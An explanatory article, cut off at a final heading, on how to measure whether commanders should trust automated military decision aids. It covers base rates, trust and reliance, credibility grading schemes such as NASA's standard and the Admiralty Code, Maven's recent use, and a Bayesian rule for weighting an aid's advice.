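# Credibility classes of automated decision aids and how to measure whether a commander should trust them

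## What it means for a commander to trust a decision aid

A decision aid gives a person information, an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. In military use, that person is a commander, the officer who makes the decision and answers for it, whether running one ship's air-defence watch or a whole theatre of war. The aid may be wrong, and the commander can rarely check it fully in the time available but must still give its output some weight. How much weight to give it is a question for decision analysis (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), engineering psychology and military equipment testers.

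The term "decision aid" covers a wide range of systems. In *Analytic Procedures for Designing and Evaluating Decision Aids*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Miller, Morris and colleagues (1980) included both simple information-processing devices and systems that project the consequences of alternative actions. A radar display is among the simplest aids, since it only shows where the aircraft are. Other aids label what the sensors pick up, rank threats by urgency, or match weapons to targets. The most complex compare or even draft courses of action, the military term for alternative plans for reaching an objective. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, militaries have had such support systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on hand-built decision trees, while many recent ones learn from data. Wood and colleagues also warn that a criticism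 of one kind of system often does not apply to another, so an evaluator has to start by specifying the aid and what it does.

A hypothetical track aid uses the sensor record of an aircraft's movements, called a track, to label the aircraft as hostile or not hostile. It flags 93% of hostile aircraft and 7% of harmless ones. The officer who uses it is right 80% of the time when working alone. A hypothetical planning aid compares courses of action for an operation and recommends one. The track aid makes the same kind of judgment thousands of times, so people can count its mistakes. A commander carries out a plan only once, and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone, so the planning aid has no measured error rate.

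### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The track aid flags 93% of real threats (its hit rate) and 7% of harmless cases (its false-alarm rate). To work out the chance that a particular aircraft labeled hostile really is hostile, the officer also needs the base rate, which is how common real threats are among all the cases the aid judges.

Suppose 1,000 tracks cross the screen and half are hostile. The aid flags 465 of the 500 hostile aircraft and 35 of the 500 harmless ones, so 93% of its warnings are true. Now suppose there are 10,000 tracks, of which only 100 are hostile. The aid still labels 93% of all tracks correctly, but it flags 93 hostile aircraft and 693 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 12% of its 786 warnings are true. Its "not hostile" label is wrong less than once in a thousand times (7 missed threats among 9,214 aircraft cleared). In this second case, a commander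 has good reason to believe the aid when it clears an aircraft and much less reason when it flags one.

### Trustworthiness, credibility, trust and reliance

People use "trust" to mean several things that an evaluator has to measure separately. Trustworthiness is how well an aid actually performs on a given task under given conditions. Credibility is how much reason a user has to believe its output. Trust is the user's attitude. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output.

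Trustworthiness, credibility, trust and reliance can all differ for one officer on one night. Suppose a ship carries the track aid through a narrow strait full of airliners. The aid was tested over open ocean, and its trustworthiness in the strait is lower than anyone yet knows, since it labels only 75% of tracks correctly there. The officer has the trial report, which gives a figure of 93%, and should discount that somewhat for the change of waters, so the aid's credibility is perhaps in the high eighties. The officer's trust is much lower, because yesterday the aid labeled a friendly helicopter hostile, and the officer has since thought it little better than a coin toss. Then, at three in the morning, eleven tracks appear at once with a minute to deal with them, and the officer relies on the aid completely, acting on all eleven labels. An interviewer would conclude that this officer distrusts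 the aid, while an analyst with only the ship's log would conclude that the officer trusts it.

Lee and See attribute such gaps to factors that come between attitude and action, such as workload, lack of time and the user's confidence in their own skill. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe the opposite mismatch, in which a driver professes trust in a navigation system's rush-hour routes but takes the usual road anyway. They note that another much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. On their account the two definitions fit together because a person weighs their attitude towards the aid against the perceived risk of the situation, then forms an intention to use the aid or not. Using "trust" only for the attitude, as Lee and See do, leaves "reliance" for what the person does.

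### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the aid's trustworthiness. Over-trust is trust above what the aid's performance warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. The officer in the strait under-trusts the aid, believing it is right only half the time when it is right 75% of the time there. An officer who believed the trial report would over-trust the aid, even though the report is the best evidence available. Calibration depends on how well a belief matches the facts, so a reasonable user can still be badly calibrated when the evidence comes from conditions unlike those in which the aid is used.

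Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, where the user acts on bad guidance. An officer using the track aid makes an error of omission by ignoring an attacker that the aid failed to flag, and an error of commission by firing on an airliner that the aid wrongly labeled hostile. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the user knows that it performs better. For example, an officer who is right 80% of the time might habitually overrule an aid that is right 93% of the time.

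Calibrated trust alone does not lead to sensible reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who judges the navigation system accurately but underrates their own knowledge of the roads, and so follows the system when they should not. The officer with the track aid needs a fair idea of both the aid's 93% and their own 80%, and people do not always know their own figure.

### Why "accept or reject" is a poor way to put the choice

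In what Miller and colleagues call the traditional view, the decision-maker looks at the aid's conclusion and either adopts it or rejects it in favour of intuition. They object that the decision-maker has no guidance on when to do which and often cannot understand the aid's technical workings. Their more serious objection is that the decision-maker loses information either way, by discarding either the aid's valid data and logic because they are hard to understand or intuitive insights because they are hard to model.

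The track aid lets us put figures on the loss. Assume that half the tracks are hostile, that the officer is right 80% of the time about both hostile and harmless aircraft, and that the officer's mistakes are independent of the aid's. A hostile label on its own then means a 93% chance that the aircraft is hostile, or odds of 93 to 7. If the officer has also judged the aircraft hostile, the odds rise fourfold and the chance is 98%. If the officer has judged it harmless, the odds fall to a quarter and the chance is 77%. An officer who simply accepts labels treats these two aircraft alike, while one who rejects the label in the second case acts as if the chance were 20%. Whether to fire at 77% also depends on how much harm would come from missing an attacker or destroying an airliner, which the label does not indicate.

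Miller and colleagues proposed treating the aid as a special kind of expert. Sensible people take an expert's useful but imperfect answer into account without always following it to the letter. How far a commander should move towards the aid's answer depends on its credibility. They defined credibility formally by comparing the aid's results with those it would give once no further modelling or information could change them.

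A commander who evaluates each recommendation from a decision aid can end up less accurate than either the aid or the commander alone. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a text from the late 1980s, imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them but, having spent time on the advice, gets only 40% of the rejected cases right. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 55%. If the user has some sense of when the aid is wrong, and accepts 70% of its good advice but only 30% of its bad, accuracy rises to 66%. This is an improvement, as Lehner and colleagues say, but it is still below the 70% that the user would get by accepting everything. By the same formula, a much more discerning user, who accepts 90% of the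 good advice and 10% of the bad, would reach 77% and beat the aid.

The officer with the track aid has a milder form of the same problem. If the officer sets aside half the labels at random and judges those tracks unaided at the usual 80% accuracy, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 86.5%. This does not refute Miller and colleagues, because the users in the example accept or reject whole answers, the habit they argued against in the 1980 report. But an officer with only a minute to decide often does the same. Discretion then helps only if the officer can pick out the wrong labels better than chance.

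### From shipboard computers to the 1980 report

The US Navy met the problem as soon as it began to take computers to sea. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), a student thesis at the Naval War College, covered the uses of shipboard computers and the possibility of making decisions by computer. That same year the Navy was due to begin sea evaluation of the Naval Tactical Data System, which collects radar and other data and shows tracks as symbols on a console. By 1963 researchers at Johns Hopkins University were studying how far commanders would accept and use automated command-and-control procedures. In the 1970s the Office of Naval Research paid for a programme of work on operational decision aids. As part of that programme, *The Impact of Computer-Based Decision Aids on Organization Structure* (Spector, Hayes and Cram, 1976) examined how such aids would affect a task force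 staff. When Miller and colleagues looked at the Naval Tactical Data System in 1980, they found that enlisted operators were turning unclear radar signals into symbols and that all later decisions depended on those judgments, but the system gave the operators no way to report how confident they were. Mistakes spread quickly to other ships, which had trouble tracing them. Miller and colleagues thought the most fundamental improvement would probably be an aid that could take in, process and display uncertainty.

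### Decision aids in use in 2026

The US military's Maven Smart System combines both kinds of running example in one piece of software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the system, whose main contractor is Palantir. Maven merges many data streams onto one map; in 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available means of striking it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models answer questions in plain English, and a former Maven technology chief has said they can help analysts develop courses of action.

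The United States has used Maven heavily in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a rise in users from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Kahn and colleagues list systems used by other armed forces. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data. Beyond targeting, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied how similar tools could speed up ammunition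 resupply and the planning of daily air sorties.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the US campaign, said in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. If so, Maven is a decision aid in the strict sense, but observers dispute how much the humans actually decide. CSIS holds that the system can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgment. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the system's output and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An operator in that position resembles the officer in the strait, who relied on every label without trusting any of them.

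Counts of targets struck and of users do not show which of these views is right, because they measure speed and scale, not how often the system is correct. The saving in staff does not measure accuracy either. In exercises, some 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). For an earlier campaign, in Somalia, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US military AI had reduced harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, a commander may have no idea how often an aid is right, even when its speed is known.

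## Sorting decision aids into classes of credibility

An evaluator often has to judge an aid before anyone has counted its mistakes. A sensible start is to group it with similar aids, which usually need the same tests. Evaluators can sort aids by the job they do, users' reasons for believing them, or the evidence collected about them. The same aid can rank high under one scheme and low under another, so calling an aid "highly credible" means little unless the speaker names the scheme.

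### What the aid does

Miller and colleagues placed aids on a spectrum, with measuring devices, such as a display of the objects that a radar has detected, at one end. The display estimates an aircraft's position, and the measurement error is the gap between that estimate and the true position. They thought that the value of such a device might follow directly from this error, given how important the decision is, how serious the consequences of a wrong estimate would be, and how uncertain the commander was beforehand. Even a perfect display has no value to a commander who already knows where the aircraft is. To get the aid's total value, the evaluator multiplies its value in each type of situation by how often that situation arises, and adds up the results.

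At the other end are aids that structure a whole decision. Such an aid helps the commander set out the options, the chance events that could follow each one and the value of each outcome, and then works out which option is best. For these aids, the evaluator has no measurement error to start from. Miller and colleagues instead expressed credibility as the precision of a probability distribution. Credibility is higher when the user expects the fully worked-out result to fall within a narrower range. They warned against thinking of credibility as a physical attribute of a model, because two people may feel very differently about the same one.

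The track aid is close to the measuring end, because each aircraft is either hostile or harmless and investigators can often find out which. The planning aid is at the opposite end. Many military decisions fall in between, with a structure that stays the same while the details change. When an unidentified aircraft approaches a task force, for example, the choices are much the same each time, but the weather, the aircraft's path and the readiness of the fleet differ. Miller and colleagues suggested drawing one decision tree for the whole family of cases and calculating an aid's value over the likely range of details. They had not yet validated the method.

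They also divided decision-making into seven functions: acquiring information, interpreting it, storing and recalling it, structuring and summarizing it, analysing the situation, evaluating the decision, and transmitting the result. The track aid interprets information, while the planning aid analyses the situation and evaluates the decision. An evaluator can list the functions a decision needs, cross out those the staff already perform well, and check whether the aid performs the rest. An accurate aid may add little if it repeats what the staff can already do.

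Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, reported a German Army study from the late 1990s that sorts aids more simply, by the kind of decision they support. It uses three categories borrowed from NATO. In a simple decision, anyone who knows the facts knows what to do. An automatable decision would be just as clear once the facts were known, but they are not known yet. Complex decisions belong to the commander, and a machine can only support them. Labeling a track is part of an automatable decision, and choosing a plan is a complex one. Calling a decision automatable describes its structure and does not settle whether a commander should let a machine fire. Tolk and Kunde found that mathematical planning methods helped most with routine, well-defined problems such as choosing a route, whereas commanders most needed help with unique decisions.

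Sorting aids by function helps an evaluator choose a test, but it does not show how good an aid is. A broken radar, for example, is still a measuring device. Miller and colleagues accepted this limit and described their classifications as a guide to evaluating aids, not a working measure of an aid's value.

### Why the user believes it

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, sorted computer systems by what leads a person to believe them. They defined credibility as believability, a quality that the user perceives. In their account people judge whether a source is well-intentioned and unbiased, which they call trustworthiness, and whether it is knowledgeable and competent, which they call expertise. Their "credibility" is therefore close to trust as Lee and See define it, and their "trustworthiness" concerns motives, where an equipment tester would mean performance.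 They distinguished four types of credibility:

- **Presumed credibility** comes from general assumptions. An officer new to the ship may believe the track aid because computers seem objective. Many writers have supposed that people are in awe of computers, but Tseng and Fogg found no solid evidence that people believe them more readily than human experts, and some studies suggested the reverse.
- **Reputed credibility** comes from third parties, such as the testers who reported that the track aid is right 93% of the time. It can also come from a mere label. In one experiment, people found a technology more credible when researchers called it a "specialist" than when they called it a "generalist", although nothing else differed.
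- **Surface credibility** comes from simple inspection. In laboratory experiments, cool colours and a balanced layout made users see an interface as more trustworthy.
- **Experienced credibility** comes from using the system over time and seeing whether it turns out to be right.

An officer can quickly gain experience with the track aid, but that experience may be misleading. Where hostile aircraft are rare, most of the aid's alarms are false, and an officer who remembers them may also come to doubt its "not hostile" labels, which are almost never wrong.

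By contrast, a commander gains experience with the planning aid slowly, and that experience is weak evidence of whether the aid chose well. The commander's belief in it therefore has to rest mostly on assumptions, reputation and appearance. A tidy presentation, such as a map with ranked options, may influence the commander more with the planning aid than with the track aid, even though the commander is less able to check what is behind it.

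Tseng and Fogg also reviewed how computers lose credibility. Errors reduce it, and small errors do disproportionate harm. One study found that large errors did more damage than small ones, but less than proportionally, and another found no difference. The effect of errors also depends on the setting. Error rates as high as 30% did not make drivers dismiss a car navigation system, but Tseng and Fogg expected a similar rate to make people reject a cash machine.

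A system can regain credibility by giving good information for a while, or by making the same error so consistently that users learn to expect it and allow for it. For example, if the track aid always labels one type of friendly helicopter hostile, officers soon learn to discount that label and can keep using the rest. Both ways require people to keep using the system, but people who have lost faith in a system tend to switch it off.

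Users who misjudge a system make either a gullibility error, believing a system that does not deserve belief, or an incredulity error, rejecting one that would have helped. People who know the subject well judge a system more strictly and are more prone to incredulity. People who are in an unfamiliar situation, or who have already failed at the task alone, accept a system's output more readily. It was unclear whether explaining how a system works helps, since one study found that the explanation lowered credibility and others found the opposite.

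The two errors match under-trust and over-trust, and they reveal a gap in the scheme. If credibility is only a perception, a user cannot be wrong about it. A belief can be an error only if it differs from the system's actual performance, which none of the four types measures. The types help predict whether officers will believe an aid and what might change their minds, but an evaluator who wants to know whether officers should believe it needs evidence about the aid.

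### What evidence stands behind it

NASA has one of the most detailed schemes for grading such evidence. It often builds a single spacecraft that it cannot test with repeated flights, so it depends on models more than most industries do. A commander whose plan can be carried out only once is in a similar position. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, grades a model from 0 to 4 on eleven factors.

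Five factors concern the model's capability, meaning what its developers have shown that it can do: the origin of the data used to build it, verification (whether the software does what its designers specified), validation (whether its results match reality), technical review, and management of the development process. The other six concern the results of a particular use: how well the proposed use fits the model, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results to small changes, technical review again, and management of the work. The levels for three factors, somewhat simplified, are:

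| Level | Validation | Fit between model and use | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range | Within the range covered by validation; nearly identical to earlier uses | Statistical analysis of all outputs, covering all known sources of uncertainty |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range | Within the range covered by verification; minor differences from earlier uses | Numerical estimates for most outputs, covering all known sources |
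| 2 | At least some important outputs match a representative system | Within the model's working limits; moderate differences from earlier uses | Numerical estimates for most sources, with a partial account of their effect on the outputs |
| 1 | The concept behind the model suits the problem | Right type of model for the purpose; first use, or very different from earlier ones | Descriptions of the sources, without their effect on the outputs |
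| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Under NASA's approach, the evaluator first grades the possible consequences of the decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and the model's influence on it, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling, when there is no other information). These grades help set the lowest acceptable level on each factor. The developers then assess the capability factors before they release the model, and the users assess the results factors each time they apply it. A model must meet every condition of a level to get that level. NASA advises against combining the factors into one score, so the decision-maker sees all of them side by side.

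If testers ran the track aid on real open-ocean patrols and later confirmed what each aircraft was, the aid might earn a 3 for validation and a 4 for fit on another such patrol. In the strait full of airliners, the validation evidence is the same, but the fit drops to 2 at best. The 2024 revision of the standard makes this easier to see because it separates the capability assessment from the results assessment, which earlier versions mixed together.

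The planning aid could score well on verification if programmers have checked that it adds up fuel and distances correctly. It might score only 1 on validation, because its account of how the enemy will react is sensible but untested. Its fit is also low, because each operation differs a good deal from the last. Its influence may be higher than that of the track aid, which has moderate influence when the officer can also use a radar picture and a radio. But when the officer has eleven tracks and one minute, there is no time to consult anything else, and the track aid's influence is in effect controlling.

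Five of NASA's ten centres declined to concur with adopting the standard in 2008, according to a presentation on its early use (NASA, 2010). The presentation also quoted a caution that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale assesses results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that, all else being equal, more rigorous work deserves more belief. But all else may not be equal, because a team can document and review every step of a planning model whose central assumption about the enemy is false.

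Keeping the scores separate also has a drawback, since a commander has little time to read eleven ratings. Some industrial users prefer a single label. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a prostep ivip white paper for engineering companies, uses overall credibility levels and relates them to the risk of the decision. A single label is quicker to read but can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 4 each for data, verification and process management but 0 for validation averages 3, a fairly good score, even though nobody has shown that its results match reality.

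### Applying the grades to AI

In a handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) applies the same factors to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. For these models, it regards the choice of training data as perhaps the most significant evidence. The evaluator should ask whether there was enough data, whether it included abnormal conditions, and whether the model has learned coincidental patterns. Data can also be "too clean", leaving the model unable to handle noisy real inputs, as would be the case for a track aid trained only on clear radar returns.

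Outsiders often cannot answer these questions. The handbook notes that even "open" AI models often come without their training data. It also says that the factors may fit less well when AI does not predict a real system's response, as with chatbots, and that other criteria should apply in those cases. A language model that drafts courses of action may therefore need a different kind of assessment from a simulation that estimates how long each one will take.

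Medical regulators have taken up similar ideas. V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for computer models of medical devices, adapts several of NASA's concepts. In what it called its first guidance on AI in drug development, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a framework for AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The framework has seven steps and judges a model's output for a specific "context of use", in light of the model's risk, according to *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Under the framework, a model with more influence on the decision needs more evidence. Published in January 2025, it was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

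Under this approach, an evaluator sets the risk level before looking at the evidence. A track aid would need modest evidence if it only sorted recordings for training, but very thorough evidence if officers fired weapons based on its labels.

### Military accreditation

The US Department of Defense (DoD) makes a yes-or-no decision instead of assigning grades. Its general policy (DoD, 2024) requires models and simulations that support its decisions to go through verification and validation, followed by accreditation, an official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The record must identify the model's version, intended use and data sources, and the authority who made the decision.

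DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for models that stand in for live trials, describes how testers reach that decision. They first write the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate, and then use those criteria to guide how they collect live data. Nobody may accredit the model until validation is complete for the intended part of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which forces will use the system.

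Under this approach, the track aid could be accredited for open-ocean patrols but not for the strait. The planning aid might be accredited for comparing supply routes, because convoys can provide live data on travel times, but probably not for predicting which plan will defeat an enemy. Accreditation at least means that a named authority accepted the aid for the job. But an aid that barely met its criteria gets the same certificate as one that far exceeded them, so the certificate does little to help an officer decide how much weight to give a label.

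DoD's general policy on models has no standard credibility classes for decision aids. It advises practitioners to assess a model's maturity, such as its history of use, and how much confidence earlier validation gives, but it sets no levels for either. Another armed force, or a separate rule for military AI, may have adopted such classes. The closest thing to a shared military standard is a code that NATO countries use to grade intelligence reports.

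### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence officers give each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The system is known as the Admiralty Code:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
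| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The rater bases the letter on what is known of the source, mainly its past record, and the number on how well the information agrees with everything else. An improbable story from a usually reliable agent gets a B5. In *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) proposed the code as a standard way to describe the output of decision aids, with identity checks at security checkpoints as their main example. In one case, an identity document comes from a source with low reliability, but the check on the document gives a highly credible result. They conclude that the document is very likely valid, which an overall grade for the source would have obscured.

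This separation suits the track aid. With its trial record, it might rate a B over open ocean, and an F in the strait until someone tests it there. The number depends on the particular aircraft. A hostile label could rate a 1 if another ship has independently identified the aircraft as hostile. Where only one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, an unsupported hostile label has about a 12% chance of being true, so it deserves a 4 or 5 even though it comes from a B source.

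The planning aid would mostly rate F6, since it has no record and nothing confirms its forecast. Parts of its output might rate higher. For example, its estimate that a column will reach a bridge in six hours could rate F1 if the supply staff independently calculate the same time. The aid's inputs may also have their own grades, because a plan depends on reports about where the enemy is. An evaluator who traces the inputs, as NASA requires, might find that a carefully built model relies on D4 reports.

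The code also separates two situations that NASA's validation levels can merge. It gives an F to a source that nobody can judge and an E to one that there is reason to think unreliable. On NASA's scale, a model with a sound concept stays at level 1 for validation whether nobody has compared its results with data or somebody has and the results were poor. A commander would want to know which of these had happened. The code's weakness is that it attaches no percentages to its words, so two raters could reasonably give the track aid different letters.

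### When the schemes disagree

Suppose a company sells the track aid but keeps its training data secret. The aid rates 0 for the origin of its data, but it rates highly for validation because it gets 93% of labels right in a well-run trial. Over open ocean, the trial result should count for more because it directly measures what the officer cares about. In the strait, the lack of information about the training data matters much more. If the evaluator knew that the company had trained the aid on crowded air lanes, they would have some reason to expect it to work well there. Without that knowledge, only a new trial can help.

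A planning aid from a respected laboratory, with an elegant display, could have high reputed and surface credibility while its validation stands at 1. It would also be at the most sophisticated end of Miller and colleagues' spectrum, which a salesman might present as a mark of quality. A plain radar display would look dull in comparison but have far better evidence behind it. An evaluator who finds this pattern should expect gullibility errors, because the planning aid's reputation and appearance encourage more trust than the evidence supports. Incredulity errors are more likely when a sound aid has a bad reputation among its users.

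### When a class lapses

A credibility class applies to an aid in a particular use, because the same software can perform very differently in different conditions, as the track aid does in the strait. A class should therefore lapse when the conditions that supported it change.

**A software update** is the most visible change. An accreditation applies to the version on record, and the Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40*, an instruction on accrediting models, requires a new accreditation when modifications exceed set thresholds. Thresholds are easier to set for hand-written software, where engineers can often confine a change to one part. Retraining a learned model can alter any of its labels, even when the change seems small. The evaluator should at least run the new version on the old test tracks and compare its score and its mistakes with the old version's. Suppose the update eliminates the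 false alarms about friendly helicopters but introduces an equal number about transport planes. The score stays at 93%, but officers who have learned to discount helicopter warnings will now ignore good ones and believe the false ones about transports.

A new theatre changes the cases that the aid has to judge. DoD's testing manual requires a review of whether earlier validation applies to the new use. Both the aid's accuracy and the base rate may change, and with them the share of hostile labels that are true.

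**A new adversary**, or an old one with new tactics, can invalidate an aid's credibility class even if the software and location stay the same. NASA expects users to renew their records after any change to the model or the real system it represents, and for a military aid that system includes the enemy. In the US military, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. The planning aid is especially vulnerable because its ranking of plans may depend on its predictions of the enemy's response. The track aid is also vulnerable if hostile pilots learn to fly like airliners, and nothing on the ship's console would show that they had.

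A change in human oversight can also call for a new assessment of risk, as IntuitionLabs notes in writing about the FDA's draft. If a ship cuts its watch from three officers to one, the track aid's labels will be checked less and have more influence, so evidence that was sufficient for the larger watch may no longer be enough.

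## Weighing an aid's advice on a one-off decision

A commander who knows all of NASA's grades for the planning aid still has to decide how far to move towards its recommendation. The aid has no measured error rate to guide that decision. In their 1980 report, Miller and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases. It averages the aid's estimate of a plan's value with the commander's own and gives more weight to the more precise estimate.

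The analysis covers an aid that helps a commander draw a decision tree, a branching diagram of options, chance events and outcomes. The commander supplies a probability for every event and a value for every outcome. The aid then recommends the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its outcome values weighted by their probabilities.

### The perfectly credible model

To judge how precise an estimate is, an evaluator has to know what quantity it estimates. The planning aid estimates the value of an attack, which Miller and colleagues take to be the value the commander would settle on after all the modelling and information-gathering feasible before the decision. The attack's eventual result would be a poor target because it depends partly on luck. They call a model perfectly credible if the decision-maker expects that no further feasible modelling or information-gathering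 would change its results.

Miller and colleagues' simplest example is a coin toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 cannot predict a single toss, yet it is perfectly credible, because nothing anyone could feasibly learn before the toss would change that probability. Measurements of the thumb's speed and the coin's height above the floor might change it, but in most cases nobody can make them in time. A probability of 0.5 that the next US president will be a Republican is much less credible, because more information or more thought could easily change it. Nickerson and Boyd, in *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, had used a stricter standard, a "perfect model" that predicts the value of every option with certainty. Miller and colleagues rejected that as a definition of credibility because almost no real decision allows such a model.

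Credibility in this sense is separate from risk. A bet on a fair coin that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of exactly 50. Further study won't change that value, even though the actual payoff will always be 50 above or below it.

The Cuban missile crisis shows what makes one model more credible than another. Miller and colleagues drew two decision trees for it. In the simpler tree, President Kennedy either blockades Soviet ships or does not, and a blockade leads to nuclear war with probability p. In the larger tree, the Soviets try to run the blockade with probability q, and war follows with probability r if they try and s if they do not. The larger tree also splits the "no blockade" branch according to whether the United States takes economic reprisals. The trees are consistent with each other, because p must equal qr + (1 − q)s. With invented figures of 0.3 for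 q, 0.2 for r and 0.01 for s, p is 0.067.

Most people would find the larger tree more credible because Kennedy could judge its parts with more confidence. Detail alone is not enough, since it is easy to draw a still more detailed tree that deserves less belief. If an adviser had asked Kennedy for p directly, he would have had to guess at a whole chain of events at once, and he would probably have revised the guess on reflection. *A Perspective on Modeling in Decision Analysis*, which the 1980 report cites, similarly describes models as a way to break a hard judgment into easier ones and to express the user's subjective uncertainty rather than describe the world objectively.

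### Credibility as precision

Real models are not perfectly credible because people make errors when they supply probabilities and values, just as instruments make measurement errors. Miller and colleagues therefore ask the commander for a range around each input. They then use ordinary probability theory to carry the ranges through the tree and calculate a probability distribution for the perfectly credible value of each option. They define the model's credibility as the precision of that distribution, or one divided by its variance.

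Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing, and the commander puts the probability of success at 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far off an estimate typically is. The attack has an expected value of 70, with a standard deviation of 10, so the model's credibility, which is one divided by the variance, is 1/100, or 0.01. If the commander is also unsure what success is worth, and that estimate also has a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the result rises to about 12 and the credibility falls by a third.

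Before using the aid, the commander also estimates the value of each option by intuition, again with a range. Call the intuitive value vd and its credibility cd, and call the model's value vm and its credibility cm. The rule is:

updated value = (cm × vm + cd × vd) / (cm + cd)

updated credibility = cm + cd

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Miller and colleagues treat the commander's intuition as the initial belief and the model's result as the evidence. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the commander multiplies them and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The product's height at a possible true value v depends on the sum cd(v − vd)² + cm(v − vm)². A smaller sum gives a higher curve, so the curve peaks where the sum is smallest, at the weighted average above. The coefficient of v² in the sum is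 cd + cm, so the product is a new bell curve with that precision.

Morris, who co-wrote the 1980 report, had already developed this approach for human experts, and the report applies it to a model. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) presented the first theory of weighing experts' opinions that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a decision-maker should multiply their own prior distribution by that of a calibrated expert, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often the expert turns out to be right.

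### Attack or hold

Suppose that holding the present position is worth a certain 50, and that the commander is considering the attack just described. The procedure has six steps:

1. The commander records an intuitive judgment. Attacking seems worth 40, with a standard deviation of 20, so intuition favours holding.
2. With the aid's help, the commander builds the tree, which values attacking at 70.
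3. The commander gives a range for each uncertain input, here the probability of success.
4. The aid calculates its own credibility from those ranges. Its standard deviation is 10, so its credibility is 0.01, four times the 0.0025 of intuition.
5. The aid calculates the updated value: (0.01 × 70 + 0.0025 × 40) / 0.0125 = 64.
6. The aid adds the credibilities to get 0.0125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.

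Attacking is now worth 14 more than holding, so the choice changes. The commander takes part only in steps 1 to 3.

With the other figures fixed, the updated value stays above 50 as long as the aid's standard deviation is below about 28, so the commander does not need to know it exactly. A commander who suspects that 10 is too low can ask whether the true figure might be as high as 28, which is easier than estimating it.

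The 1980 report's instructions for measuring the ranges contain an error. They ask the commander for a range that has a 70% chance of containing the value, centred so that the value is equally likely to fall on either side of the best estimate. On a bell curve, this range extends about one standard deviation either side of the centre, but the report treats its full width as one standard deviation. In the example, the ranges are 20 to 60 for intuition and 60 to 80 for the aid, so a commander who followed the instructions would use standard deviations of 40 and 20 instead of about 20 and 10.

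The slip does not change the updated value, which is still 64, because it cuts both credibilities to a quarter and leaves the weights in the same proportion. But it also cuts the updated credibility to a quarter of what it should be, so the commander would think the estimate had a standard deviation of 18 instead of 9.

### When more modelling is worth the trouble

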